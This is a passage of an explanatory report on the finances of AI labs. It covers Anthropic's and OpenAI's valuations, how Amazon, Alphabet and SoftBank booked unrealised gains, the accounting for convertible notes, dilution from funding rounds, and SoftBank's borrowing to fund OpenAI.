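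Low margins could greatly increase the revenue required. New Constructs argues that open models leave companies such as Anthropic without the power to set prices, and that Anthropic doesn't have a viable business. At the 10% margin New Constructs assumes, the formula requires more than $1 trillion of revenue in five years for a $1.5 trillion valuation, or growth of 73% a year. Anthropic's costs are also hard to cut if sales disappoint. Tully reports that the company has signed infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, 70% of which it cannot cancel. Slow growth would therefore probably reduce its margin.

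Anthropic's results so far are better than New Constructs' description suggests. It made an operating profit in the second quarter, and customers kept paying for Claude when cheaper open models were available. But two good quarters do not show that it can reach and sustain a 25% after-tax margin. Profitability is the weakest part of the case for the listing price, because Anthropic has already exceeded the required growth rate but has never come near the required profit.

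### Whether valuations follow revenue

If investors price AI companies by their revenue and growth, Anthropic should have overtaken OpenAI in valuation after overtaking it in sales. Events broadly followed that order.

Anthropic's run rate rose about ninefold in 2025, while OpenAI's rose less than fourfold. But OpenAI still had the larger run rate in early 2026, when investors valued it at $852 billion and Anthropic at $380 billion. By early April, Anthropic's run rate was above $30 billion, compared with just over $25 billion for OpenAI in February. Anthropic's valuation passed OpenAI's on 28 May, when Anthropic announced a funding round that valued it at $965 billion.

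Some investors were willing to pay that much a little earlier. By mid-May, *Seems pretty clear Claude is winning this AI race* had reposted a press report of a fund offering to buy Anthropic shares at a valuation of $1.05 trillion. These private bids for existing shares were reported second-hand, but they also came after Anthropic's run rate had passed OpenAI's.

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in recognised revenue at about the same time as in valuation. In the first quarter, OpenAI had sales of $5.7 billion, nearly $1 billion more than Anthropic, according to the website Live in the Future. Anthropic was far ahead in the second quarter, but that quarter ended a month after the May round, so investors in the round must have relied on monthly sales and the run rate. Counting revenue net would delay Anthropic's lead in run rate by a few weeks at most, since even its net figure was above $42 billion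 in May.

This is only one case of one company overtaking the other, and the prices date from different months. Investors had mostly settled OpenAI's $852 billion price in February, so nobody knows what they would have paid in late May. By then Anthropic was also close to its first operating profit, so investors may have been responding to its improving margins as much as to its sales.

Valuations do not rise in proportion to revenue. Between February and May, Anthropic's run rate grew 3.4-fold and its valuation 2.5-fold. In April, the forecasting company FutureSearch raised its forecast of Anthropic's value at listing by only 15%, to $643 billion, after learning that the run rate had risen 58%, from $19 billion to $30 billion. Anthropic's shares were worth $1.28 trillion at the end of their first day of trading, by the narrower share count, which was about twice the forecast.

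Prices can also move a long way without any news about revenue. Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17, up 17% (Kitson, 2026, *Anthropic sees valuation fall back below $2tn after strong stock market debut*). By 4 December they were 45% above the listing price, although the latest filed results were still those for the third quarter. Under the formula, buyers at the higher price needed revenue growth of 55% a year instead of 44%.

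OpenAI's autumn round shows how a rival's multiple can affect a company's price. OpenAI hurried to finish the round before Anthropic's listing to avoid a direct comparison, according to a Reuters report relayed in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rushes To Close $30 Billion Funding Round Ahead Of Anthropic's IPO*. OpenAI's original target valuation of $1.4 trillion was 28 times its annualised revenue. Pritchard (2026) writes in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* that investors could now check OpenAI's price against Anthropic's public figures.

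At Anthropic's listing multiples, OpenAI would have been worth only about $885 billion based on four times its third-quarter revenue, or $925 billion based on its annualised revenue. But after Anthropic's shares rose, the same calculations gave about $1.3 trillion, slightly more than OpenAI was asking. OpenAI was still struggling to fill the round, so its multiple can't have been the only obstacle. Its run rate had stopped growing, and it was losing more than a dollar for every dollar of sales. A buyer who expected either to continue had good reason to pay a lower multiple for OpenAI than for Anthropic.

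## Who owns the unrealised gain

An unrealised gain is a rise in the value of something its owner has not yet sold. Someone who bought a share at $10 and could now sell it for $100 has an unrealised gain of $90. Selling realises the gain, and the cash comes from the buyer. If the owner keeps the share and the price falls back to $10, the gain disappears.

When a funding round raises a company's share price, the gain belongs to whoever already holds shares. The company gets only what the new buyers pay. The new buyers have no gain when the round closes, because they have just paid the new price.

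> existing holders' gain = rise in post-money valuation − new money

For Anthropic between February and May 2026, in billions of dollars:

> (965 − 380) − 65 = 520

A holder with 1% of Anthropic after the February round had a stake worth $3.8 billion. If Anthropic issued no other shares in between, the May round diluted that stake to 0.93%, worth $9.0 billion, for a paper gain of $5.2 billion. If February's valuation had been twice as high, the gain would have been only $1.4 billion, but Anthropic would have received the same $65 billion in May.

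The $520 billion is a rough figure because the calculation uses the same price for every share and doesn't subtract what employees must pay to exercise their options. The same calculation for OpenAI gives existing holders a gain of a little under $400 billion between its March round and its unfinished autumn round, priced at $1.25 trillion.

### Why the gains are so much larger than sales

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and probably about $10 billion for the three and a half months between the two rounds. Holders therefore gained around $50 for every dollar customers spent in those months.

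That ratio compares a few months of sales with a change in investors' expectations for all future years. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion to over $47 billion between the rounds, so each extra dollar of annualised revenue came with about $16 of gains. When investors pay 20 or more times annual revenue, a fast-growing company's valuation will nearly always rise by more than the company's sales over the same period.

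Anthropic can't pay its bills with the $520 billion. It could pay suppliers from revenue, from the $65 billion or from earlier savings. To use the holders' gains, it would have to persuade them to sell shares to someone else and then give it the proceeds, for example by buying new Anthropic shares. The holders also couldn't have counted on selling all their shares at the May price.

### How investors record a gain

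The quarterly accounts of large investors such as Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, show some of these gains. The accounts rely on fair value, which Amazon's first-quarter filing, *Form 10-Q* (2026), defines as the price an asset would fetch in an orderly sale on the date in question. A listed share's fair value is its market price, but for shares in a private company the investor has to estimate it from recent deals and its own assumptions.

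American accounting rules treat an investment differently depending on its form and on how much influence the investor has.

| What the investor holds | When its recorded value changes | Where the gain or loss appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed shares | Every quarter, with the market price | Net income |
| Private shares, without significant influence | When the company sells similar shares at a new price, or when the investment is impaired | Net income |
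| Convertible notes of the kind Amazon holds | Every quarter, by estimate | Outside net income until the investor converts or sells |
| Shares that give significant influence but not control | When the company makes a profit or loss, or issues shares | Net income |

The second row shows Amazon's Anthropic shares. Amazon recorded them at $32.0 billion at the end of March 2026 and bought another $5 billion of shares soon afterwards. Anthropic's valuation rose by a factor of 2.37, from $380 billion after the February round to $900 billion before the new money in May. If Amazon bought the extra shares at February's price, its $37 billion holding would have become $87.6 billion, a gain of $50.6 billion. Amazon recorded an increase of about $50.5 billion, which is about what the change in price would produce.

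### What Amazon and Alphabet reported

Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of other income for the second quarter of 2026, mostly from Anthropic. That was two-thirds of its profit before tax and nearly twice its operating income of $27.5 billion. In the third quarter of 2025, it made $9.5 billion from Anthropic (Amazon, 2026).

The table gives pre-tax figures. Amazon's are for Anthropic alone, except in the second quarter of 2026, when its total for other income included some smaller items. Alphabet's cover all its shareholdings.

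| Quarter | Amazon | Alphabet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third, 2025 | $9.5 billion | $10.7 billion |
| First, 2026 | $16.8 billion | $36.9 billion |
| Second, 2026 | $53.4 billion | $99.0 billion |
| Third, 2026 | No large gain | −$8.7 billion |

Amazon gave the first-quarter figure in its earnings release. *Google and Amazon's biggest profit driver last quarter was their Anthropic stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) describes it as more than half of Amazon's pre-tax profit, but it was 42% of the $39.8 billion total.

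Amazon could not spend any of this gain. In its cash flow statement, Amazon subtracts the $53.4 billion from net income to calculate how much cash the business produced. Over the twelve months to June, it reported $135.3 billion of net income but had a cash outflow of $7.6 billion after paying for data centres and other equipment. Amazon also paid Anthropic $10 billion for new shares in the second quarter, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*.

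Amazon deducted $18.2 billion for income tax in the quarter but paid only $2.7 billion. It deferred most of the rest, and much of the deferred tax will presumably fall due only if Amazon sells Anthropic shares.

Alphabet's net income for the second quarter was $112.1 billion, perhaps the largest quarterly profit any company has reported. Investment gains contributed $77.1 billion of this after tax, more than two-thirds of the total, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX just handed Google the biggest profit quarter* (Roytburg, 2026). Its quarterly filing shows that Alphabet had realised only $278 million of the $99.0 billion pre-tax gain by selling investments (Alphabet, 2026).

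It is harder to tell how much of Alphabet's gain came from Anthropic, because Alphabet also owned shares in SpaceX, which listed in June, and does not name its main private holding. Roytburg credits both companies without dividing the gain between them, while Ortutay (2026) credits only SpaceX in the headline, *Alphabet's SpaceX stake fuels a $98 billion gain, beating estimates*. Alphabet disclosed that during the quarter it revalued $87.9 billion of shares in companies that were still private at the end of June. If all of those were Anthropic shares, previously recorded at February's price, they produced a gain of about $51 billion. Anthropic therefore probably accounted for no more than about half of the $99 billion.

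Amazon's operating income rose 61% from a year earlier to $28.1 billion in the third quarter, but its net income fell slightly because it had no Anthropic gain like the previous year's. Alphabet's operating income rose 30%, but its net income fell 24% after it lost $8.66 billion on its shareholdings, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The most likely cause is a fall in SpaceX's share price. Alphabet held $94.1 billion of SpaceX shares at the end of June and now has to value them at their market price, so a fall of about 9% would account for the loss.

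Roytburg also interviewed Robert Willens, a tax and accounting consultant, who recalled that critics warned of this volatility in 2018, when companies had to start counting unrealised gains as profit. Operating income excludes these gains, so it is a better measure of how Amazon's or Alphabet's own business is doing.

### Whether investors can raise the price of their own shares

Willens finds the accounting uncontroversial, but he was struck that Amazon and Alphabet can influence the value of an asset they already own. An Apple shareholder has to accept a price set by millions of buyers and sellers, but the few investors in a private company's latest round set its price. Amazon and Alphabet have been among those investors at Anthropic, and they also have large cloud contracts with the company.

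The possible reward for overpaying is large. Suppose an investor owns 15% of a company worth $900 billion and buys another $5 billion of shares at a price 10% too high. It overpays by about $450 million, but if the other investors in the round pay the same price, the value of its existing stake rises by $13.5 billion.

That gives the investor a motive to inflate the price, but there is little evidence that this happened at Anthropic. The firms that led the May round had no cloud business to promote, and public buyers later paid more. An inflated price would also have been a poor way to make a lasting profit, because Amazon and Alphabet must record a loss if a later price is lower.

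The concern is more serious when one investor provides most of a round, or invests on the condition that the company buys the investor's products. Even then, the gain is not a payment from the company to the investor. When such a gain raised Amazon's profit by tens of billions of dollars, Anthropic was still taking money from its backers.

### Microsoft and the equity method

Microsoft has recorded its investment in OpenAI under the equity method (last row of the table of accounting rules). An investor uses this method when it has significant influence over a company but does not control it. Accountants usually presume such influence when the investor holds at least 20% of the votes. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 reorganisation. Amazon's shares in Anthropic, by contrast, carry no votes.

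Under the equity method, an investor adds its percentage of the company's profit to its own, or subtracts its percentage of the loss. It does not revalue its stake at the price of a new funding round. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $13.5 billion, including pay in shares. If its net loss was the same, an equity-method investor with a 25% stake would have subtracted about $3.4 billion from its own profit, even though OpenAI was seeking a higher valuation that autumn.

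A new round can still produce a gain under this method, but a much smaller one. If a hypothetical lab's assets exceed its debts by $10 billion, an investor with a 30% stake records that stake at $3 billion. If the lab then loses $4 billion, the investor books a $1.2 billion loss and lowers the stake to $1.8 billion.

The lab then sells new shares for $50 billion at a post-money valuation of $500 billion. The investor's stake falls from 30% to 27%, but the lab's net assets are now $56 billion, so the investor's share of them is $15.1 billion. Under the equity method, the investor books a gain of $13.3 billion, which reflects its share of the new cash. Amazon's method would instead reflect its share of the valuation, which is $135 billion at the price of the round.

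Two investors in the same company can therefore report opposite results. Amazon revalues its OpenAI shares when it observes a new price for them. It paid $50 billion for them in 2026, at the price of the March round. If the autumn price holds, Amazon could add about $20 billion to its profit without selling a share. An equity-method holder would keep reporting its part of OpenAI's losses, partly offset by any new money OpenAI raised.

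### Why Anthropic records a loss when its value rises

A company does not normally record a gain or loss when the price of its existing shares changes. Convertible notes are different because they are a liability of the company until they convert into shares.

Suppose a company borrows $1 billion through a note that the lender can convert into 100 million shares at $10 each. If the share price later rises to $100, the lender can claim shares worth $10 billion, so the fair value of the company's debt rises from $1 billion to $10 billion. The company records the $9 billion increase as a loss, even though it has paid no cash.

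In billions of dollars, leaving out interest:

| | Note issued, shares at $10 | Shares at $100 | After conversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash received from the lender | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Debt in the accounts | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Total loss recorded | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Value of shares issued to the lender | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Under ordinary terms, the company would never have to pay $10 billion in cash. A lender who can take $10 billion of shares has no reason to ask for the original $1 billion. The lender would prefer repayment only if the shares were worth less than the loan, and the debt would then be back near $1 billion.

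The loss does matter to the other shareholders. Suppose they own 900 million shares and the whole company, including the lender's claim, is worth $100 billion. After conversion they own 90% of it. If the company had instead waited and raised the $1 billion by selling shares at $100, it would have issued only 10 million shares, leaving the other shareholders with about 99%. The lender's $9 billion gain therefore came at their expense. That is not necessarily unfair, because the lender took the risk when the company was worth much less.

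Anthropic records changes in the value of its convertible notes, and these changes accounted for $72.4 billion of its $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026. The net loss was one of the largest half-year losses any company has reported, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 IPO prospectus shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Many companies keep convertible notes in their accounts at roughly the amount they borrowed, so they never record this kind of loss.

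Much of that charge corresponds to a gain in Amazon's accounts. Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic's notes between 2023 and 2025 and has since converted some. The notes it still held at the end of March had cost about $5.9 billion, and it valued them at $42.2 billion. In the second quarter, Amazon recorded a further pre-tax gain of $55.7 billion on the category of investments that includes these notes. The category's other investments are mostly corporate bonds, whose price changes had been tiny. Amazon converted no notes that quarter, so they were worth roughly $98 billion by the end of June.

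This $55.7 billion is separate from the $53.4 billion in Amazon's net income. Amazon reports it under other comprehensive income, which few news reports mention. Counting both the shares and the notes, Amazon's paper gain on Anthropic in the second quarter was about $106 billion before tax, twice the amount in the headlines.

Nolan reported in November that Anthropic's net loss in the third quarter was $23.3 billion, mostly because of the notes. Over nine months, the company reported about $104 billion of net losses on $33.2 billion of revenue, while its operations produced cash. The charge on the notes doesn't affect how long Anthropic's money will last, but the number of shares the notes can convert into affects what percentage of the company each share represents.

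OpenAI's accounts for 2025 seem to contain something similar. Cape Fear Advisors gives a net loss of $60.4 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, and attributes the gap of nearly $40 billion to changes in the value of convertible and preferred securities. If that is right, about two-thirds of OpenAI's reported net loss did not come from running the business.

### What happens when the notes convert

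On conversion, the lender exchanges the note for shares. The company removes the debt from its accounts and adds the same amount to shareholders' equity, which is what it owns minus what it owes. In the example, the earlier losses reduced equity by $9 billion, and conversion raises it by $10 billion. The net increase is $1 billion, the amount of cash the lender provided.

The company no longer has to repay the loan, and later rises in the share price do not add to its losses. It receives no new money, and it does not reverse the losses it reported in earlier years. The other owners' percentage stakes fall, although a valuation on a fully diluted basis may already include the lender's shares.

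While Amazon holds a convertible note, it keeps the gain on that note out of net income. When the note converts into shares, Amazon moves the accumulated gain into net income. This added $3.3 billion to its profit in the first quarter of 2025 and $4.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so part of the $16.8 billion Amazon reported for early 2026 reflected price rises from previous periods. Later gains on the shares go straight into net income.

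### Why the two sides' entries do not match

Cape Fear Advisors writes, "The investor's gain is the issuer's charge." This is true of the notes, but probably not of Amazon's $12.3 billion first-quarter gain on its Anthropic preferred shares, to which Cape Fear Advisors also applies it. Anthropic owes shareholders no repayment that grows with the share price, so it would not normally record a loss when their shares become more valuable. Most of the $520 billion that holders gained between February and May never appeared in Anthropic's income statement.

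Even for the notes, the two companies' totals differ. Amazon's pre-tax gain on the category that includes them was $56.8 billion in the first half of 2026, while Anthropic's charge was $72.4 billion. Other noteholders presumably account for much of the difference. Amazon and Anthropic also value the notes separately, and even careful estimates can differ by billions of dollars because the notes don't trade on a market.

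Timing causes larger mismatches. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon raised the value of its preferred shares by $12.3 billion, but its notes gained only a little over $1 billion. The February round set a new price for both. Amazon had to keep the shares at their old price until the round, but it estimates the value of the notes every quarter and factors in expected share sales. Its December value for the notes therefore probably already included much of the February increase.

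In the third quarter, by contrast, Anthropic held no funding round, so Amazon had no new price for its preferred shares and reported no large gain in net income. Anthropic still had to estimate what its notes were worth, shortly before a listing that investors expected to value the company far above $965 billion. That revaluation accounted for most of the $23.3 billion loss Anthropic recorded.

If Anthropic's share price fell, Amazon would report a loss on its shares, and Anthropic would report a gain on any notes still outstanding. Anthropic could then report a large net profit in a quarter when investors had lowered their valuation of the company.

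## How a higher valuation brings in cash

A rise in valuation adds nothing to a lab's bank balance, but it changes the terms on which the lab can raise money. The argument that this can keep a loss-making lab going has five steps:

1. A company survives as long as its savings and the cash coming in cover its bills.
2. Investors will supply cash in return for shares they expect to rise in price.
3. The higher the share price, the less of the company its owners give up for the same cash.
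4. Investors who have already made gains are readier to buy again, and their gains attract others.
5. A lab whose valuation keeps rising can therefore run losses for years.

### Paying the bills on time

A company can survive a loss, but it fails if it cannot pay a bill when it is due. Even a company with plenty of cash now can have enormous bills to pay later. According to *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026), Anthropic has signed leases and other deals committing it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the coming years.

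The payment dates matter more for survival than the total. Anthropic must pay $70 billion of the $900 billion within twelve months, and even before it listed, it had about twice that in cash and available credit. It can pay this year's bills, but whether it can pay the rest depends on future sales and fundraising.

### Why anyone buys the shares

A lab that loses money has no profits to share with its owners, so investors mostly expect to make their return by selling their shares at a higher price. Someone who wants 12% a year will pay $100 for a share only if they expect it to sell for $112 next year. A buyer who wants the same return will pay that $112 only if they expect the share to sell for about $125 the year after.

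This looks circular, and it would be if resale were all that buyers could hope for. The price of a share can be written as:

> price today = (cash paid to the owner next year + price next year) ÷ (1 + required return)

Next year's price depends in the same way on the year after. Repeating the step gives:

> price today = value today of all cash paid to owners up to year N + price in year N ÷ (1 + required return)^N

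If the company never pays its owners anything, only the last term is left, and the share price has to rise by 12% a year forever. A company worth $1.5 trillion today would have to be worth $45 trillion in thirty years and $434 trillion in fifty, which is several times what the whole world now produces in a year. At some point nobody could afford to buy. An investor who expected that wouldn't buy just before it happened, so the previous owner would have nobody to sell to, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier owner, back to the present. The expected resale price must therefore depend ultimately on expected profit, which the company can pay out as dividends or use to buy back shares.

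But investors only have to expect the profit, which can be many years away. An investor who plans to sell in 2028 needs buyers that year who still believe the lab will make a profit in the 2030s. Investors can therefore be rational to back a lab that loses money for years. The share price can also collapse long before any profit was due, if buyers stop expecting one.

Some investors may also buy shares they consider overpriced, hoping to sell them to someone more optimistic. This can keep the price above what likely profits would justify, sometimes for a long while. The plan is riskier with a private company because its shares are hard to sell quickly.

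If the profits never arrive, whoever holds the shares at that point takes the loss. The lab may have spent the investors' money years before.

### What owners give up

The percentage sold in a funding round can be written in terms of the pre-money valuation:

> percentage sold = new money ÷ (pre-money valuation + new money)

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026. The table shows what share of the company the owners would give up to raise that much once, and then every year for three years at the same pre-money valuation. The last column gives the resulting stake of an owner who had 10% before the first round.

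| Pre-money valuation | Sold in one round | Kept by the original owners after three rounds | Value of the 10% stake, before the first round and after the third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $852 billion | 5.0% | 86% | $85.2 billion, then $76.9 billion |
| $426 billion | 9.6% | 74% | $42.6 billion, then $34.8 billion |
| $100 billion | 31% | 33% | $10.0 billion, then $4.8 billion |

At a valuation of $852 billion, the original owners could pay for thirteen such years and still own just over half the company, whereas at $100 billion they would lose their majority in the second year.

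The stake loses value in every row, although the valuation is the same each year. After the first round in the top row, the company is worth $897 billion, including the $45 billion it just raised. If investors value it at $852 billion a year later, the share price has fallen by 5%. For the share price to stay level, the valuation before each new round has to rise by as much as the company raised in the last one. Investors must therefore believe that the money the lab burned has created something worth at least as much.

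A holder's stake can also grow in value while its percentage shrinks. Suppose the company starts at $852 billion and its share price rises by 30% between one round and the next. After three rounds of $45 billion, a 10% stake has shrunk to 8.9% but is worth $144 billion. Selling new shares at a fair price doesn't reduce the value of existing owners' stakes at that moment, because they own a smaller part of a company with more cash. They lose if the company later wastes the cash or sold the shares too cheaply.

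The labs have used higher valuations to raise more money rather than to sell smaller stakes. OpenAI's pre-money valuation rose almost fivefold between October 2024 and March 2026, but the stake it sold rose from 4.2% to 14.3% because the later round was so much larger. Raising that round's $122 billion at the October 2024 valuation would have required selling 45% of the company.

If cash burn grows faster than the valuation, dilution speeds up again. If a lab was worth $852 billion before each of three rounds and raised $45 billion, then $90 billion, then $180 billion, its original owners would have 71% after three years instead of 86%.

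A company also cannot set a high price on its own. A higher price lets existing owners keep more of the company, but new investors get a smaller stake for the same money. Someone who buys into OpenAI at $1.25 trillion needs it to reach at least $2.5 trillion to double their money, so a higher price makes the shares harder to sell unless investors also expect more from the business.

### How earlier gains help the next sale

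Investors tend to treat a gain as evidence that they judged a company well. Fund managers can cite it when asking their clients for more money, and investors who don't own a stake start to worry about missing out. SoftBank had just reported a very large gain on OpenAI when its finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, argued at a Tokyo briefing in late 2025 that the risk of not investing was greater than the risk of investing, according to the finance website Parameter.

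Past gains are poor evidence of future ones, though, and each gain makes another of the same size harder to achieve. Anthropic's share price more than doubled between the February and May rounds of 2026. At market prices, investors in the May round had roughly doubled their money by early December. For the next buyers to do as well, Anthropic would have to be worth more than $4 trillion.

A paper gain also gives an investor no cash to invest. It is even a reason to stop buying, because more of the investor's wealth is now in one company. To invest more, the investor has to sell something else or borrow, and the gain makes borrowing easier.

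A lab with a rising valuation can cover years of losses by selling shares, but only while investors expect enough profit to justify both the share price and the cash burn. If those expectations fall, the lab has to sell more shares to raise the same amount, just as earlier investors are losing confidence.

### Paying staff in shares

A higher share price also helps a lab between funding rounds, because the lab can use shares in place of cash, most of all to pay staff. OpenAI's pay in shares came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $10.4 billion at a yearly rate. Paying that yearly amount in cash would have raised the company's forecast burn for the year from $45 billion to roughly $55 billion.

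At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, $10.4 billion of shares is 0.8% of OpenAI. At its March 2025 valuation of $300 billion, it would have been 3.5%. Anthropic's pay in shares was probably about $1.1 billion in the same quarter. At a yearly rate, that is 0.3% of its $1.5 trillion listing valuation but 7% of its March 2025 valuation. These percentages are approximate, because accountants value shares at their price when granted and spread the cost over the years employees must work to earn them.

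Suppose a lab offers an engineer 10,000 shares at $100 each, worth $1 million in total. If the price doubles, the shares are worth $2 million. The engineer then has a strong reason to stay until all the shares are earned, and the lab has issued no extra shares. If the price halves, the shares are worth $500,000 and the engineer may leave for a rival. To restore the original value, the lab would have to hand over another 10,000 shares or pay $500,000 in cash.

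Paying staff in shares still costs a company some cash. Staff usually owe income tax when they receive the shares, and many companies keep back some of the shares and pay the employee's tax in cash.

### Letting staff sell

Tender offers let employees of a private company sell their shares for cash. Employees who see no way to sell will value the shares at less than the official price and ask for more of them, or for higher salaries.

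In October 2025, a group of buyers that included SoftBank bought $6.6 billion of shares from OpenAI employees at a valuation of $500 billion, according to press reports cited by Parameter. The shares amounted to 1.3% of the company. OpenAI benefited because the sale made its shares more useful as pay.

A tender offer can compete with a funding round, since a buyer who spends $1 billion on employees' shares may have $1 billion less for new ones. OpenAI raised $122 billion within months of its tender offer, so any such competition did little visible harm to its fundraising. A tender offer can also make unsold shares less effective at retaining staff, because an employee who has just become rich may decide to retire.

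Ortutay reports that Anthropic's stock market listing lets employees begin to sell their vested (fully earned) shares. Of the 980 million shares in the initial offering, Anthropic sold 956 million, for about $79 billion before fees, and existing holders sold 24 million, for about $2 billion.

### Buying companies with shares

A lab can also buy another company by giving that company's owners new shares. In May 2025, OpenAI agreed to pay about $5 billion in shares for the part it did not already own of io, a hardware start-up co-founded by the designer Jony Ive. At OpenAI's $300 billion valuation at the time, its existing owners gave up about 1.6% of the company. At $852 billion, they would have given up 0.6%. For a purchase of the same size, Anthropic's owners would have given up 7.5% of the company at its March 2025 valuation and 0.5% at its May 2026 valuation.

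A company's owners will accept a lab's shares as payment only if they believe the shares' official price. If the shares are really worth half that price, a seller who accepts $5 billion of them receives only $2.5 billion in value. A lab that suspects its shares are overpriced has good reason to pay with them, so a careful seller will ask for more shares or some cash.

### Borrowing against a high valuation

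A high valuation can help a company borrow, because it suggests that the company could sell new shares to repay its debts. If the company fails, shareholders lose their money before lenders do. In October 2024, a day after announcing its $6.6 billion funding round, OpenAI arranged a $4 billion credit line with a group of banks despite heavy losses.

Anthropic has $6.2 billion of debt, which its filings describe as "substantial", according to Ortutay. At its listing valuation, Anthropic could repay all of it by issuing 0.4% more shares. If its value fell by 99%, to $15 billion, it would have to sell 29% of the company to repay the debt, if it could find buyers.

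The valuation is therefore least reliable when a lender needs it. A bank can seize chips or buildings, but it can't make investors buy shares. This gives lenders a reason to keep such loans small relative to the valuation, as Anthropic's is. Ortutay also reports that borrowing has become more expensive, partly because lenders fear that AI companies have taken on too much debt without a clear path to profit.

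An investor can borrow too, using its own holdings as security, and invest the cash in the lab. The lab does not have to repay that money. SoftBank has financed much of its investment in OpenAI this way.

### SoftBank's gains on OpenAI

SoftBank had invested $2.2 billion in OpenAI by March 2025. By October 2026 it had invested $64.6 billion, for about 13% of the company. The table draws on SoftBank Group's *Q1 FY2026 Earnings Results* (2026) and, for the last two rows, on a Chinese report of its next results, 观点新媒体's *软银第二财季亏损1.12万亿日元 对OpenAI累计投资646亿美元* (2026). The first two valuations are calculated from the costs and gains. The costs include indirect investments, so not all of the money went to OpenAI itself.

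| Date | Total invested | Recorded value | Unrealised gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | $2.2 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.1 billion |
| March 2026 | $34.6 billion | $79.6 billion | $45.0 billion |
| June 2026 | $44.6 billion | $89.6 billion | $45.0 billion |
| September 2026 | $54.6 billion | $99.6 billion | $45.0 billion |
| October 2026 | $64.6 billion | – | – |

Nearly all of the gain came in the year to March 2026. SoftBank booked a gain of ¥2.16 trillion (about $14.6 billion) on OpenAI between July and September 2025. More than half of that was on shares it had not yet bought. SoftBank had agreed in March 2025 to invest more at a pre-money valuation of $260 billion, and other investors were now willing to pay a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. This made SoftBank's right to buy at the old price more valuable, and it recorded the increase as profit.

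SoftBank booked another ¥3.93 trillion (about $25 billion) in gains on OpenAI between January and March 2026, when the $122 billion round set a new price. SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026) lists total investment gains of ¥7.29 trillion for the year, and the two quarters of OpenAI gains equalled 84% of that total. Net income for the year was ¥5.0 trillion, or $31.3 billion.

Bloomberg's *SoftBank Profit Jumps After Emboldened Son Bets More on OpenAI* (2026) describes the gains as boosting SoftBank's confidence to invest even more in OpenAI. That fits the argument about past gains, although Son had been determined to invest heavily in AI anyway.

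### How SoftBank paid for the shares

SoftBank could not spend any of the $45 billion gain, so it sold other investments and borrowed. It sold its whole stake in the chip maker Nvidia for $5.83 billion in October 2025 and planned to put some of the proceeds into OpenAI, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025). Including that sale, it raised $10.1 billion by selling shares in three companies between October and December, the financial publication IFR reports. It also raised $9.1 billion from margin loans, which are secured on shares, and $6.1 billion from bonds.

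In February 2026, SoftBank promised to pay OpenAI three instalments of $10 billion each. To fund them, it arranged a $40 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with longer-term financing. More than thirty financial institutions took part.

SoftBank limits its borrowing by a ratio that connects debt directly to unrealised gains:

> loan-to-value = net debt ÷ value of holdings

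SoftBank's policy is to keep its net debt below 25% of the value of its holdings in normal times and below 35% in exceptional ones. Between March and June 2026, its net debt rose from ¥8.2 trillion to ¥10.8 trillion, but the ratio fell from 17% to 13% because the value of its holdings rose even faster.

Under the 25% limit, a $45 billion gain on OpenAI lets SoftBank borrow another $11.25 billion, slightly more than one of the three instalments. In this way, a gain that belongs entirely to an investor can end up as cash in the lab's account. However, the fall in the ratio between March and June came mostly from shares in Arm, the British chip designer that SoftBank controls. SoftBank recorded no gain on OpenAI in those months, so OpenAI's rising price was not the main reason it could borrow.

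This room to borrow can shrink quickly. Arm's share price fell from about $355 at the end of June to $275 on 5 August, and the value of SoftBank's holdings fell from ¥83.1 trillion to ¥69.0 trillion. If net debt stayed the same, the ratio would have risen from 13% to about 16%.

Lenders were much less comfortable with OpenAI shares as security. In June 2026, SoftBank's attempt to borrow $6 billion against them stalled as lenders questioned the valuation, according to The American Bazaar's *SoftBank faces setback in bid for OpenAI-backed financing* (2026). Stanciuc's *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* (2026) reports that SoftBank reopened the talks in July, seeking $10 billion and offering a corporate guarantee. Under the guarantee, SoftBank itself would have to repay the loan if the borrowing fund could not.

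SoftBank signed the two-year loan in August with a group that included Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan. If the value of the OpenAI shares falls sharply, the borrower may have to provide cash as extra security or repay early, according to 智通财经's *软银(SFTBY.US)AI豪赌再加码！抵押OpenAI股份获百亿美元贷款* (2026). The article also quotes an analyst at the rating agency S&P who considered Arm's credit sound but OpenAI very fragile. Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion, but the banks were unwilling to rely on that valuation alone. They lent about a tenth of the recorded value of SoftBank's whole OpenAI stake and still wanted a claim on SoftBank's other assets.

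SoftBank borrowed another $11.9 billion in September through a two-year loan from around twenty banks, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). During the quarter it also sold $10 billion of dollar bonds and ¥1 trillion of yen bonds, and increased its margin loan on Arm shares by $5 billion to about $25 billion, according to 凤凰网's *软银第二季度净亏损约70亿美元，数据中心预付款与融资成本双重承压* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. In all, it raised a record $56.5 billion in three months.

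On 1 October, SoftBank paid OpenAI the last $10 billion with money from bonds it had sold in September. It also repaid what it had drawn from the bridge loan and cancelled the undrawn part. OpenAI had now received the full $30 billion, and SoftBank still owed the longer-term debt.

### What caused SoftBank's $7 billion loss

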